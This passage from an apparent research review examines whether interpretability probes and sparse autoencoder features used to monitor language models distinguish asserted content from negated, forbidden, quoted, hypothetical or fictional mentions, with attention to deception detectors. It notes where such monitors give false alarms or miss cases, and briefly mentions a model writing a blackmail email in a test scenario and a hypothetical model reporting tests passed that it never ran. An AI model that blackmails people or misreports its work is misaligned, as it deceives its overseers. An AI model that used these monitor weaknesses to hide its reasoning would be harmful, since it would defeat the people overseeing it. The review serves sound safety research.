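In two of their tasks, the model had to hold in mind either a member of a category or the answer to a sum. They counted a trial as positive if the target was the top word at any layer and any copied token. There were several kinds of prompt:

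- With no mention of the target, it almost never appeared.
- With a bare mention and no instruction, it appeared in most trials.
- With an instruction to concentrate on it, it appeared only modestly more often.
- With "whatever you do, do not think about" it, it appeared about as often as after a bare mention.
- With a statement that it "is irrelevant to this task", it appeared much less often, but still more than without any mention.

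These conditions distinguish the two versions of the white bear effect. Telling the model not to think about the concept produced a much stronger signal than not mentioning it, but no stronger than mentioning it in passing. The prohibition itself neither raised nor lowered the signal much, while calling the concept irrelevant lowered it considerably.

The counting method can affect the result. Suppose there are 250 combinations of layer and token, and the target has a 1 percent chance of coming first at each one. If the chances were independent, the target would come first at least once in 92 percent of trials (1 − 0.99²⁵⁰), but an average over all the combinations would barely change. A signal with a few sharp peaks can therefore look strong in this test and weak in Lindsey's averages. The target almost never appeared when the prompt didn't mention it, so the signal isn't just noise.

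Counting peaks doesn't fully explain the difference between Claude and Gemma either. In the Gemma replication, even the highest decoder score per sentence was 10.3 under "don't think", against 91.4 under "think". *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs* applied the Jacobian lens to open models and detected the concept far more often under "think" than under "don't think", although it used one chosen layer per concept. *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* tried Gurnee and colleagues' instructions on open models and found no larger effect on concept vectors than with Lindsey's, so the wording of the prompt isn't an obvious explanation.

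Where the readings were taken probably explains most of the gap between the probes and the Gemma results, but a forbidden concept still seems to persist into the response more in the Claude models than in the open models. Lindsey's results support this, with a signal above baseline in most Claude models. The reason isn't clear, but size alone is unlikely to explain it, because some of the open models are very large.

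### A signal that accompanies the forbidden thought

If the target appears about as often after a prohibition as after a bare mention, another part of the activation might still distinguish the two cases. Gurnee and colleagues found a possible example when they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 not to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while copying a sentence. The lens showed "damn" as well as "bridge".

The experiment tested 40 concepts, with instructions to think or not to think about each. Under both instructions, the concept was among the lens's top five words at some copied token in nearly every trial. Words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93 percent of "don't think" trials and "damn" appeared in 82 percent, but neither appeared in any "think" trial. In the base model, before its training as an assistant, the "don't think" figures were only 17 percent for the "fail" words and 30 percent for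 "damn".

This is good evidence that a model stores a topic and its status separately. A monitor that read only "bridge" would get much the same result whether the thought was requested or forbidden, but the accompanying words differ between the two cases.

Gurnee and colleagues tentatively interpret "damn" as a sign that the model detected its failure to suppress the concept. But the concept surfaced in almost every trial, so there were hardly any successes to compare with. The word might instead appear with any instruction that is hard to follow. One could test this by finding prompts on which the same model sometimes succeeds and checking whether "damn" appears only after the concept does.

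### When the forbidden word is the natural one

In the copying experiments, the forbidden word was unrelated to the sentence. A prohibition is harder to follow when the context makes the word likely. Mann and colleagues measured this using the output probabilities of nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B. Their prompts named a topic, forbade a word and then added up to 1,024 tokens of distracting text. For example, a prompt might tell the model to write about farm animals without mentioning sheep, then continue with a sentence about cows and pigs.

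Their main measure of rebound is

Δ = log₂ p(word after this much text) − average log₂ p(word after the most text)

If the probability of "sheep" is 1 in 1,000 soon after the prohibition and 1 in 16,000 after the longest distraction, the rebound is log₂ 16, or 4 bits. Most of the models showed rebound, which was strongest when the distracting text was related to the topic. GPT-OSS-20B showed little or none.

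This baseline is valid only if the prohibition has worn off by the end of a long distraction, so that the remaining probability is the word's natural one. But the effect of having just read "sheep" also wears off, so a prompt that mentioned sheep without forbidding them might produce the same decline. Text about cows and pigs could also make "sheep" more likely by itself. Mann and colleagues defined a second score that compares each prompt with one lacking the prohibition, but removing the prohibition also removes the word. Their claim that rebound grows with longer distractions is hard to reconcile with their summary figures. In every model but GPT-OSS-20B, the rebound had fallen to half its peak within roughly the shortest quarter of the distractions.

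They then disabled the attention heads of Llama 3 8B one at a time. Between 15 and 20 of its more than 1,000 heads accounted for at least 80 percent of the rebound effect. Heads in the first eight layers tended to lower the forbidden word's probability, while the heads that raised it most strongly were mainly in layers 12 to 17. Disabling the heads shows that they affect the word's probability, but not that they respond specifically to a prohibition. A head that generally promotes words from earlier in the text would also raise the forbidden word's probability.

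Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, compared the same question with and without a prohibition. The 2,500 questions each had an obvious one-word answer, and the prohibition was of the form "Do not use the word 'Paris' anywhere in your answer". The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. If P₀ is the probability of the forbidden word without the prohibition, the chance of breaking the rule was approximately

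p = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 P₀)

The fit gives about 5 percent when the model had almost no tendency to say the word and 45 percent when it was nearly certain to. These are averages, and individual questions varied widely around them. This pattern helps explain why copying a sentence without thinking about aquariums is so easy.

The prohibition raised the forbidden word's probability in about 16 percent of all questions and lowered it or left it unchanged in the rest. The probability rose in 27 percent of the failures, where the model's most likely answer broke the rule, and in 13 percent of the other questions. The clearest rises, averaging 41 percentage points, came from 62 failures in which the model had been unlikely to say the word beforehand. These cases come closest to a white bear effect in the output, but part of the increase comes from selecting failures, which by definition end with a high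 probability. Naming the word could also have raised its probability even without the "do not".

Rana also tested whether the model fails because it attends more to the forbidden word than to the words "Do not". It did so in 90 percent of failures and 93 percent of successes, so this pattern does not distinguish the two. The same comparison is worth making for any attention head that seems to attend to a forbidden concept.

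The difference between success and failure at avoiding the forbidden word appeared only in the last six layers. Among questions where that word was very likely, the logit lens gave it a final probability of 0.93 or 0.94 without the prohibition, both for questions where the model later obeyed the prohibition and for those where it didn't. With the prohibition, the final probability was 0.22 when the model obeyed and 0.86 when it didn't. In the successful cases, replacing the late activations at the answer position with those from the run without the prohibition undid part of the suppression. Replacing activations before layer 18 had almost no effect, probably because the instruction could still reach later layers through other tokens.

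Attention in the final layer lowered the forbidden word's logit by 1.2 when the model obeyed the instruction and by 0.8 when it failed. The MLP in that layer raised the logit even when the model obeyed, by 9.7, compared with 12.4 when it failed.

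## Do quotation, other people's states, hypotheticals and "failed to" change the signal?

A text can mention something without asserting it, even when it doesn't use "not" or forbid anything. "He suspects that she deceived him", "in the dream, she deceived him" and "she failed to deceive him" all mention a deception without stating that one took place. Researchers have directly compared activations for whose emotion a passage describes, and for objects that an image caption names without claiming that they are there. The evidence on hypotheticals, fiction and verbs like "fail" is mostly indirect, and nobody seems to have tested quotation marks.

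### Whose emotion is it?

In a conversation, the user, the Assistant or someone they are discussing might be afraid. Sofroniew and colleagues tested all three cases in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the user-Assistant comparison described earlier, readings at the end of the user's message were almost unrelated to readings at the colon before the reply. The researchers used eight prompts, including one from a user who had just put their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency, and the "loving" vector rose at the colon in all eight, whatever the user felt.

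When one speaker describes two people, token position can't separate them. To test this case, the researchers wrote 16 scenarios in which one person has one emotion "but" another person has a different one, each followed by a statement that refers to both people again. At the emotion words, the matching vectors were active from the early layers on. At a later word such as "her", which has no emotional meaning, the vector for that person's emotion was weakly active at first and became more active in later layers, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed weak. A model that had only recorded that both emotions occurred couldn't produce this difference. The result is better evidence of binding than the negation experiments on single clauses, although it shows that the model binds emotions to people, not that it binds "not" to the word it negates.

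The model also represents the emotion of whoever isn't speaking. Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues between a human and an AI Assistant, with a randomly chosen emotion for each, then averaged the activations separately over each speaker's turns. This gave four vectors per emotion, such as the human's fear during the human's turns and the human's fear during the Assistant's turns. The two vectors for the current speaker's emotion were very similar, as were the two for the other speaker's emotion. But the current-speaker and other-speaker vectors for the same emotion were nearly perpendicular. Dialogues between "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave the same pattern, so the model seems to distinguish the current speaker from the other one and to have no special directions for the Assistant.

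This resembles the role-specific directions that Wattenberg and Viégas proposed. But the other-speaker vectors also seem to contain a reaction to the other speaker's emotion. When the researchers added the vector for the other speaker's fear, the model answered "Hi, Claude" with reassurance. The vector for the other speaker's anger was closest to the present-speaker vectors for "sorry" (cosine similarity 0.36) and "guilty" (0.34). Some of this may come from the generated dialogues, if the model that wrote them was better at writing natural reactions than arbitrary pairs of emotions.

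The original vectors, built from stories, were more similar to the present-speaker vectors. If deception works like emotion, a deception vector built from stories would mainly track whether the current speaker is being deceitful. It would respond to a deceitful user during the user's turn much as it would to a deceitful Assistant during the Assistant's turn. A monitor would have to use the token's position to tell the two cases apart.

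### Emotions that a speaker hides

Someone who says "I'm not angry" may be telling the truth or hiding their anger. Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues in which a speaker feels one emotion, described in a preamble, but displays another. In one, Cameron is privately desperate after missing a promotion but discusses it calmly with a coworker. The researchers used 15 emotions, which gave 210 pairs of hidden and displayed emotion, and generated 100 dialogues for each pair. For each hidden emotion, they averaged the activations over the speaker's turns and subtracted the average across all hidden emotions.

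In every dialogue behind the resulting "anger" vector, the speaker had a reason to be angry and also hid it, so the vector could represent either the anger or the hiding. Steering results suggest that it represents the hiding. In one prompt, David owes $30,000 to a man who has threatened to kill him. Without steering, the model has David admit that he is afraid. With the hidden-fear vector added, David says, "I'm not afraid. I'm a man. I'm not afraid of anything." The researchers therefore call these emotion deflection vectors. They have very low cosine similarity with the ordinary vectors for the same emotions, but the logit lens shows that the ones for negative emotions still promote words for the emotion itself. This is consistent with hiding, since a speaker who denies being angry usually has to say "angry".

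The negation test left open whether the model represents a denied emotion in some direction other than the emotion's ordinary vector. It apparently does when the context makes the denial doubtful. In ordinary documents, the anger deflection vector was active where people said "I am not angry" or "it's okay" in situations that might well have made them angry. Comparing these with sincere denials would show whether the vector responds only to doubtful denials or to all denials.

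The same anger deflection vector was active in the Assistant's calm replies to users who called it useless or stupid, while the ordinary anger vector was not. It was also active while the model wrote a politely worded blackmail email in a test scenario. But steering with deflection vectors had little or no effect on how often the model blackmailed someone, and the vectors were also active on some very positive prompts, which the researchers couldn't explain. Activity in the anger deflection vector is therefore weak evidence of anything like concealed anger that drives behaviour.

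They also looked for a lasting record of a speaker's emotion, one that would be present at every token even while the speaker talks about something else. They trained a single probe to identify, across five kinds of text, which of 15 emotions a speaker had. Random guessing would be correct 6.7 percent of the time.

| How the text relates to the speaker's emotion | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The speaker expresses it | 71.3% |
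| The speaker hides it | 76.0% |
| The speaker talks about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| The speaker writes a story about another emotion | 76.0% |
| The speaker discusses someone else's emotion | 82.6% |

Despite these promising results, the probe's readings on ordinary documents were very low, and the passages with the highest readings had little discernible emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues concluded that the probe had probably learned quirks of the training data. The lowest figure in the table, from the neutral conversations, supports this. In those conversations, a model wrote only the preamble, and the dialogue came from an existing collection. In the other conditions, a model that knew the speaker's emotion also wrote the speaker's words, which could have contained hints of it.

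If no such record exists, the model may leave the information at the tokens where it first appeared and look it up when needed, as it did for "her" in the scenarios with two people. A low reading at one token is then weak evidence about whether the model could retrieve the emotion at the next.

### Beliefs and premises

Characters in a text can also hold false beliefs. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) gave a model short third-person stories, each paired with a belief that could be true from the main character's point of view but false from an all-knowing narrator's, or the reverse. According to Schouten, Bloem and colleagues in *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024), linear probes could accurately read both points of view from the model's activations, and steering the model along the probes' directions improved its answers to questions about characters' beliefs. This is direct evidence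 that a model can distinguish "he thinks she deceived him" from "she deceived him". A probe trained to detect truth could therefore pick up a character's belief instead.

Schouten and colleagues tested whether truth probes take account of the preceding text. They gave Llama-2 and OLMo models a premise followed by a hypothesis, and changed whether the text called the premise correct. In one version of a prompt, the text states that "Four children are playing in some water" is a correct description of a picture the model can't see. In the other, it states that the description is incorrect. Both versions then give the hypothesis "The children are wet". Other prompts used premises from school science, such as the fact that New York is in the northern hemisphere.

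The table gives the average probability that a logistic probe on Llama-2-7B assigned to the hypothesis being true. The researchers trained the probe on examples with affirmed premises, and the figures come from its most accurate layer for each dataset.

| What the text states | Science, premise supports hypothesis | Science, premise contradicts it | Picture, premise supports hypothesis | Picture, premise contradicts it |
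|---|---|---|---|---|
| No premise | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| The premise is correct | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| The premise is incorrect | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

Calling the premise incorrect removed most of its effect for the science questions but made little difference for the pictures. The probe rated "the children are wet" as likely after a sentence about children playing in water, even when the text had just called that sentence incorrect.

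A probe trained without any premises behaved similarly, giving 0.67 after an affirmed premise and 0.71 after a rejected one. This is evidence against the explanation that the original probe learned to check whether the hypothesis resembles the text before it, though that would have worked on all its training examples. Another explanation is that a rejected description is still informative. If it's wrong to describe a picture as four children playing in water, there may be three children, or they may be playing in mud. A better test would reject the premise and rule out such near misses, for example by adding that there are no people or water in the picture.

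For probes trained without premises, an unrelated premise or a string of random characters typically shifted the output about as far as the real premise did. Training with premises roughly halved the effect of irrelevant text. A change in a truth probe's output after context is added therefore does not alone show that the model has drawn a conclusion from that context.

The truth direction seems to influence the conclusions a model draws. When Schouten and colleagues pushed the activations of affirmed premises towards "false" in layers 8 to 14 of Llama-2-13B, the probability the model assigned to hypotheses that followed from them fell by up to about ten percentage points.

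All of these premises were either affirmed or rejected, so the experiment tests hypotheticals only indirectly. A direct test would put the same premises in "if" clauses. If a probe tracks only what the text asserts, its score for "The children are wet" should stay near its starting value after "If the children were playing in water, they would be wet".

### Role-play and fiction

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested a longer kind of pretence. They asked Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, supplied both possible answers in turn, and trained a probe at the word "Yes" or "No" to tell factual answers from non-factual ones. If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, their summary measure is

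margin = sum over questions of [φ(q, factual answer) − φ(q, non-factual answer)]

After a prompt that declared it "opposite day" and gave two examples of reversed answers, the probe's margin was negative, meaning that it tended to rate the wrong answers as more factual. The model's own accuracy on general questions fell from 99 to 11.8 percent. The probe may therefore have learned which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one.

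Lampinen and colleagues retrained the probe on a mixture of ordinary and opposite-day examples to get a direction that opposite day doesn't reverse. They then replayed conversations in which the model appears to claim to be conscious, or to be a god with insight into chakras. The margin stayed positive for general science questions but turned negative for questions about the topic of the conversation. In a script where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the readings switched back and forth with each turn. They take this as a sign that the direction follows the role the model is playing, and they doubt that the model's underlying knowledge changes.

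Stories presented as fiction had a much weaker effect than the role-play. After the model had apparently written a story about a civilisation inside the sun, the margin for questions about the story's subject barely changed. It changed somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model that shared the model's name.

The researchers asked their questions after the story had ended, when the user was talking to the Assistant again, but in the role-play they asked them while the Assistant was still in character. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that the model tags the story as fiction and the role-play as fact. The readings show that the story didn't carry over into later answers, but not what the truth direction does at a sentence inside the story, where a monitor would also be reading. Asking a character in the story the same questions would make the two cases comparable.

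When a user asked Claude for a monologue by a fictional AI that develops its own goals, Sofroniew and colleagues found that the "guilt" emotion vector was active throughout, most strongly where the character admits that it is no longer just carrying out its purpose. This isn't surprising, because the researchers built the emotion vectors from stories. But it shows that a fictional frame doesn't necessarily lower a concept's signal, so a high reading in fiction can occur when the model is doing exactly what the user asked.

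Models might also recognise some fiction because the events in it couldn't happen. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for directions that separate probable events (chilling a drink with ice), improbable ones (with snow), impossible ones (with fire) and inconceivable ones (with "yesterday"). For each pair of categories, they subtracted one category's average activation at the final full stop from the other's. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the resulting vectors also worked on other datasets. In one of these, the probable and inconceivable sentences contain the same words in a different order, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", so a simple count of words can't separate them.

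In the same models, these vectors sorted pairs of sentences at least as well as the model's probability for each sentence, and sometimes much better. *Shades of Zero* (2025), which supplied the sentences for building the vectors, had found that such probabilities differ between the four categories. The findings are compatible because categories can differ on average even when many individual pairs are ordered wrongly. Lepori and colleagues used the vectors from Gemma-2-9B to predict how many people would call an event possible. For someone cleaning a cloud, the prediction from the vectors was 9 percent, the prediction from sentence probability was 57 percent, and the true figure was 5 percent.

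These directions concern what kind of event a sentence describes, and a hypothetical can describe an ordinary event. "If she had deceived him" and "she deceived him" describe equally plausible events, so a model could distinguish possible events from impossible ones very accurately without marking whether either clause is asserted.

### Verbs that imply something did not happen

"She failed to deceive him" implies that she did not deceive him. Linguists call verbs like "fail" and "manage" implicative because a plain statement with one of them settles whether the event happened. Other expressions leave this open or only suggest an answer.

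| Phrase | Did she deceive him? | Did she mean to? |
|---|---|---|
| She managed to deceive him | Yes | Usually |
| She failed to deceive him | No | Usually |
| She did not fail to deceive him | Yes | Usually |
| She tried to deceive him | Open, often suggests no | Yes |
| She almost deceived him | No | Open |
| She pretended to deceive him | No | No |
| She was unwilling to deceive him | Probably not, unless someone forced her | No |

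A list of verbs isn't enough to tell whether an event happened, because grammar also matters. *Towards an Inferential Lexicon of Event Selecting Predicates for French* (2017) describes how the French counterparts of "manage to" no longer imply that the event happened when they are in the imperfective, a verb form that can present an action as still under way. Similarly, in English, someone who "was writing a letter" may never have finished it. *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models* (2026) tests language models on this problem with verbs of creation, consumption, motion towards a goal and change of state.

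*Neural models of factuality* (2018) trained recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time, to judge whether the events in a sentence happened. The networks predicted a factuality score from their internal state at the word for the event, such as "go" in "Jo managed to go". The paper also measured how closely a verb and the event it introduces agree in time, which separated implicative verbs, such as "manage", almost completely from others. For example, people can decide today to leave tomorrow, but they can't manage today to leave tomorrow. Such patterns occur in ordinary text, so a language model could learn them. But these networks were trained specifically to predict factuality, so their success doesn't show that a general language model computes the same thing without that training.

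*He Thinks He Knows Better than the Doctors* (2021) trained BERT for the same task and found that it had partly memorised the behaviour of particular verbs. It did well on "fake" and "misinform", which usually suggest that what follows is untrue. It failed on "mislead" in sentences like "someone misled him to do something", which imply that he did it. The training data contained "mislead" only in constructions where the event had not happened. "Deceive" works the same way, so a sentence about deception can imply that one thing is false and that another happened.

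Nobody seems to have directly compared a current language model's activations on "failed to deceive" and "did not deceive". The nearest evidence is that the negation features Tariq and colleagues found also responded to "fail" and "un-". The deflection vectors are the closest thing to a test of "pretended to", since the speakers in those dialogues pretend to feel something they don't.

If a model represented "failed to" only as a general negation, it would not distinguish someone who tried to deceive from someone who never considered it, a difference that matters when looking for dangerous intent. A useful experiment would compare "she failed to deceive him", "she did not deceive him" and "she chose not to deceive him", using one probe for whether he was deceived and another for whether she intended it. The intention probe should be high only for the first sentence. Neither probe should depend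 on the word "fail", since a sentence like "the letter failed to arrive" involves no attempt.

### Quotation

The contrast between use and mention is still the least studied. Schneider and Anastasopoulos listed it as an open question, and no one seems to have tested it directly on model internals since. *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts* (2026) compares internal representations of quotations, but it tests whether a particular training method makes quotations from the same speaker more alike. A model could identify the speaker of a quotation perfectly and still treat the quoted words as if it were using them itself.

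Gligorić and colleagues (2024) found that when language systems can't tell use from mention, they censor counterspeech, such as a post that repeats a hateful claim to oppose it. Teaching the systems the distinction helped.

In the picture experiment by Schouten and colleagues, every premise was in quotation marks, and only the surrounding words affirmed or rejected it. The premise influenced the probe almost as much when the text rejected it as when the text affirmed it. The experiment had no unquoted premises for comparison, so it can't show what effect the quotation marks had.

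Speakers also use "not" to reject a word. Schneider and Anastasopoulos give the example "John isn't being thrifty, he's just downright stingy", where the speaker rejects "thrifty" as too kind. "She didn't mislead him, she lied to his face" works the same way. Despite the negation, it asserts a worse deception than the one it denies. A model that lowered its deception signal after every "didn't" would wrongly lower it here, at least until it reached "lied".

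### Naming an object without claiming that it is there

The most direct test of mention against assertion comes from models that describe images. Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, studied detectors of object hallucination, which should flag a caption that asserts the presence of something not in the image. A caption such as "a bench for people to sit on" mentions people without asserting that any are present. The researchers collected 25,497 object mentions from captions by five vision-language models. For each mention, they recorded whether the object was in the image and whether the caption asserted its presence, as judged by GPT-4o from the text alone. Two human annotators checked 250 of the mentions and agreed with GPT-4o on about 91 percent.

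The detectors included linear and other simple probes trained on the captioning model's activations. The researchers set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 10 percent of ordinary, true mentions. The table shows how often a probe on a middle layer flagged mentions that made no claim.

| Kind of mention | Example | LLaVA-1.5 | Four newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | "possibly a remote control" | 64% | 63–72% |
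| Depicted | "a painting of a ship" | 43% | 51–72% |
| Purpose | "a bench for people to sit on" | 46% | 38–52% |
| Negated | "no cars are visible" | 48% | 14–36% |

On LLaVA-1.5, this probe flagged 52 percent of all such mentions but only 49 percent of real hallucinations. On the newer models, it flagged 51 to 63 percent of the mentions without a claim and 63 to 75 percent of real hallucinations. The other detectors made the same kind of mistake at rates from 11 to 80 percent.

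None of the probes in this comparison saw a mention without a claim during training, so their mistakes don't show that the activations lack the distinction. In LLaVA-1.5, the middle-layer activations did contain it, but the original training hadn't taught the probe to use it. Adding 20 mentions without a claim to the training data as negative examples cut the probe's error rate from 52 to 23 percent. Adding about 100 cut it to 6 percent, and the probe caught no fewer hallucinations than before.

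The newer models were harder to correct. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, training on all the available examples cut the error rate from 60 to 7 percent, but the probe also caught fewer real hallucinations, 57 percent instead of 69. The correction also transferred unevenly between kinds of mention. Probes trained on every kind except negation wrongly flagged at most 8 percent of negated mentions on average. When the training data left out hedged mentions instead, the average error rate on them in the newer models was 44 to 58 percent, compared with 18 to 24 percent when it included them. So these models don't seem to have one strong, general mark for "not asserted" that a probe can learn from any kind of example.

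Part of the difficulty is that the probes responded to the object's actual absence from the image. In the newer models, the original middle-layer probe flagged 73 to 83 percent of hedged mentions when the object was absent, but only 43 to 47 percent when it was present. A caption that says "possibly a bird" where there is no bird resembles a hallucination in that the object is absent, even though the caption makes no firm claim. Some of this difference comes from the captions' wording. Hsu and colleagues found that a probe on a text-only language model, which never saw the image, could also separate absent from present objects in hedged mentions, with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.75. To flag only false claims, a detector has to combine a sign that the object is absent with a sign that the caption asserts it, and the original training examples rewarded it for detecting absence alone.

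## Do sparse autoencoder features respond to the word, the topic or the thing itself?

The hallucination detectors made mistakes partly because of their training examples. Sparse autoencoders need no labelled examples, but anyone who builds a monitor from them has to choose which features to watch, usually by their labels. A feature labelled "deception" may respond to the word, the topic, descriptions of people deceiving each other, or the model's own deception.

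### How a feature gets its label

An SAE can have millions of features, too many for people to label by hand. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes the usual automated procedure. A language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a description of what the feature seems to detect. The model then uses this description to predict how active the feature will be on other passages. The feature's interpretability score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

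Researchers often illustrate a feature with the passages that activate it most strongly. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs, the largest with about 34 million features, on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They illustrated each feature with passages from the 20 texts that activated it most.

A list of the 20 passages that activate a feature most strongly can easily leave out uses that activate it almost as much. Suppose that a deception feature is active on 10,000 passages, 500 of which deny a deception. Its activation averages 9 on the denials and 10 on the rest, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. If both groups are normally distributed, the top 20 will all be above about 12.9, and there is about a 3 percent chance that they include a denial. Someone reading the list would conclude that the feature detects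 real deceptions, although a typical denial activates it 90 percent as strongly. The same applies to quotations, or to any other use that is fairly rare and activates the feature slightly less.

Even if the list did include denials, the label might not mention them. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) gives a random sample of 25 feature descriptions from Gemma-2-2B. Eight begin with "references to" and four with "terms related to", phrases that fit an assertion, a denial and a quotation equally well.

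Labels can also be wrong about the content. Grindrod discusses a feature automatically labelled as detecting physical actions involving force or effort. The examples that activate it most strongly include "eyes fluttered shut" and "her nostrils flared", so it seems to respond to verbs about parts of the body.

Templeton and colleagues checked four features more carefully by having another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the text matched the feature's label for about 1,000 activations of each. The text matched consistently when activations were strong and less consistently when they were weaker. These ratings measure specificity, meaning whether the concept is in the text when the feature is active. "She did not deceive him" would match the label "deception" about as well as "She deceived him", so even a perfect rating wouldn't show whether the feature tracks a concept as present, mentioned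 or negated.

Sensitivity, or how reliably a feature is active when the concept is in the text, was harder to measure than specificity. It is hard to collect an unbiased sample of texts about a concept, and a feature may represent something narrower than its label suggests. A monitor for deception needs both properties, because low specificity causes false alarms and low sensitivity causes missed cases.

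### Four things a "deception" feature could detect

The table gives four tests and the result to expect from each kind of detector. Only the first text contains "deceive" or a related word.

| Test | Word | Topic | Described deception | Model's own deceiving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The recipe is deceptively simple" | High | Low | Low | Low |
| "The seminar covers how people mislead each other" | Low | High | Low | Low |
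| "He sold her the car and hid the fact that its brakes had failed" | Low | High | High | Low |
| The model reports that all the tests passed, having never run them | Low | Low | Low | High |

Any two of these detectors differ in at least one row. The recipe row separates a word detector from the rest, and the seminar row separates a topic detector from one that responds only when someone in the text deceives someone. The car and test report rows separate a detector of deception described in the text from a detector of deception by the model.

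The test report needs a control in which the model ran the tests and they passed. The model can then give the same reply in both versions, and a feature that represents its own deception should be active only in the dishonest one. The car sentence is worth testing both when the model reads it and when the model writes it in a story at a user's request, because a feature that is active whenever the model writes about liars could be mistaken for one that detects lying.

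### Features that follow vocabulary

Ronge and colleagues repeated some of the experiments from *Scaling Monosemanticity* on Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs with about 32,000 features for each of its 32 layers. Some features worked as their labels suggested. One in layer 18, labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms", was active on passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese. Amplifying it changed the model's continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee.

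A feature in layer 29 labelled "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin", apparently because it detects the token "coff". When the researchers suppressed it, the model wrote about lowering a casket instead of a coffin at a funeral. A feature labelled with the word "Morocco" was active on "morsel" and "morals". Another, labelled as exposure to hazards or influential experiences, was just as active on text about a photographer getting the right exposure. Tests that used only texts about coffee, Morocco or hazards would have missed these errors.

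Other features depended on context in ways their labels didn't describe. One labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" didn't activate on "coffee" alone but did activate on "cup of poison".

One feature is relevant to how models represent hypotheticals, which other experiments have tested mostly indirectly. This layer 19 feature, labelled as detecting "would have" and similar conditional expressions, was most active on "have" after "would", and less active on "would be" and "could have". Amplifying it filled the output with hypothetical statements. The feature may mark content as hypothetical, or it may just track a common phrase. Testing it on "Had she deceived him, he might leave" would help distinguish these explanations, because that sentence is hypothetical but doesn't contain "would".

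Ronge and colleagues picked their examples to show that such problems exist, so the examples can't be used to estimate how common they are. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, provide counts for one kind of feature. Earlier studies had identified "reasoning features" by comparing text that works through a problem step by step with other text. But such text contains more words like "wait" and "let", so a feature could separate the two kinds of text by responding to those words, without representing reasoning.

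Ma and colleagues tested 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. They took each feature's highest activation in each passage and calculated

d = (average on reasoning text − average on other text) / standard deviation

The standard deviation here combines both groups. They kept the 100 features with the highest d in each combination. For each feature, they then inserted a few of the words or phrases that activated it most into ordinary web text. If the feature represents reasoning, this should have little effect on its activation. They measured the increase in activation with the same formula and used the largest effect from several ways of inserting the words. The totals below cover the 14 combinations in their main results.

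| Effect of inserting the words | Features | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Large (d of at least 0.8) | 614 | 44% |
| Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 167 | 12% |
| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | 255 | 18% |
| Negligible | 364 | 26% |

The share with at least a small effect varied from 45 to 90 percent between combinations.

Inserted words hardly affected the remaining 364 features, so these might still have represented reasoning. The researchers examined 248 of them with Gemini 3 Pro, a language model that proposed what each feature detects and then looked for counterexamples. It wrote texts with the suspected pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrased reasoning passages that had strongly activated the feature. A text without reasoning counted against a feature if it activated the feature at least half as strongly as the highest activation on reasoning text, and a paraphrase counted against it if activation stayed below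 5 percent of that maximum. None of the 248 features passed. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

This is strong evidence that a large difference between two sets of texts doesn't show what a feature represents. It is weaker evidence that the models have no features for reasoning, because the search for counterexamples could run for up to ten rounds, and few features of any kind may pass such a test. Running the same search on the well-behaved coffee feature would show how hard the test is to pass. Ma and colleagues also point out that reasoning may be spread over many features, none of which tracks it alone.

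They suggest that the way SAEs are trained favours vocabulary. Training minimises the error in reconstructing an activation h plus a penalty on the total activity of the features:

|h − ĥ|² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

Suppose a passage of reasoning has an entry of 1 in the direction for "wait" and 0.1 in each of 100 other directions, with all the directions perpendicular to each other. The small entries differ from passage to passage because people can reason in many ways. Together they have length √(100 × 0.1²) = 1, the same as the entry for "wait". The best solution reduces every entry by λ/2 and sets any entry smaller than that to zero. With λ = 0.4, the feature for "wait" keeps a value of 0.8 and the other 100 disappear. People can also deceive in many ways, so an SAE might keep the typical vocabulary of deception and lose much of the rest.

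### Features that respond to discussion and to instances

Some features respond to more than a particular word. Templeton and colleagues found one that was active on code in three programming languages when the variable "right" was misspelled as "rihgt", but not on an English sentence with the same misspelling. It was also active on other errors, such as division by zero. These programs don't need to contain the word "error", so the feature seems to respond to the coding mistakes themselves.

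Steering the feature in both directions supported this interpretation. Amplifying it made Claude predict an error message for a correct program. Setting it to a large negative value made Claude predict the output that a faulty program would have produced without its bug.

Another feature was active both on code with security vulnerabilities and on general discussions of such vulnerabilities. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues saw this as a reason for optimism, because a feature learned from discussions of a danger in an SAE's training text might also respond when the danger occurs. But a monitor that uses such a feature alone can't distinguish insecure code from a lecture about it. It would need other information about whether the vulnerability is present or only discussed, just as it might need the features for "not" described earlier to recognise a denial.

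Evidence from code also doesn't settle what happens when a model deceives someone. A bug is in the text the model reads, whereas a lie may consist of ordinary words that conflict with what the model has done. The published examples for a feature on "biding time" and hiding strength include lines about characters who wait for revenge, which are descriptions of concealment. Templeton and colleagues warn that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different.

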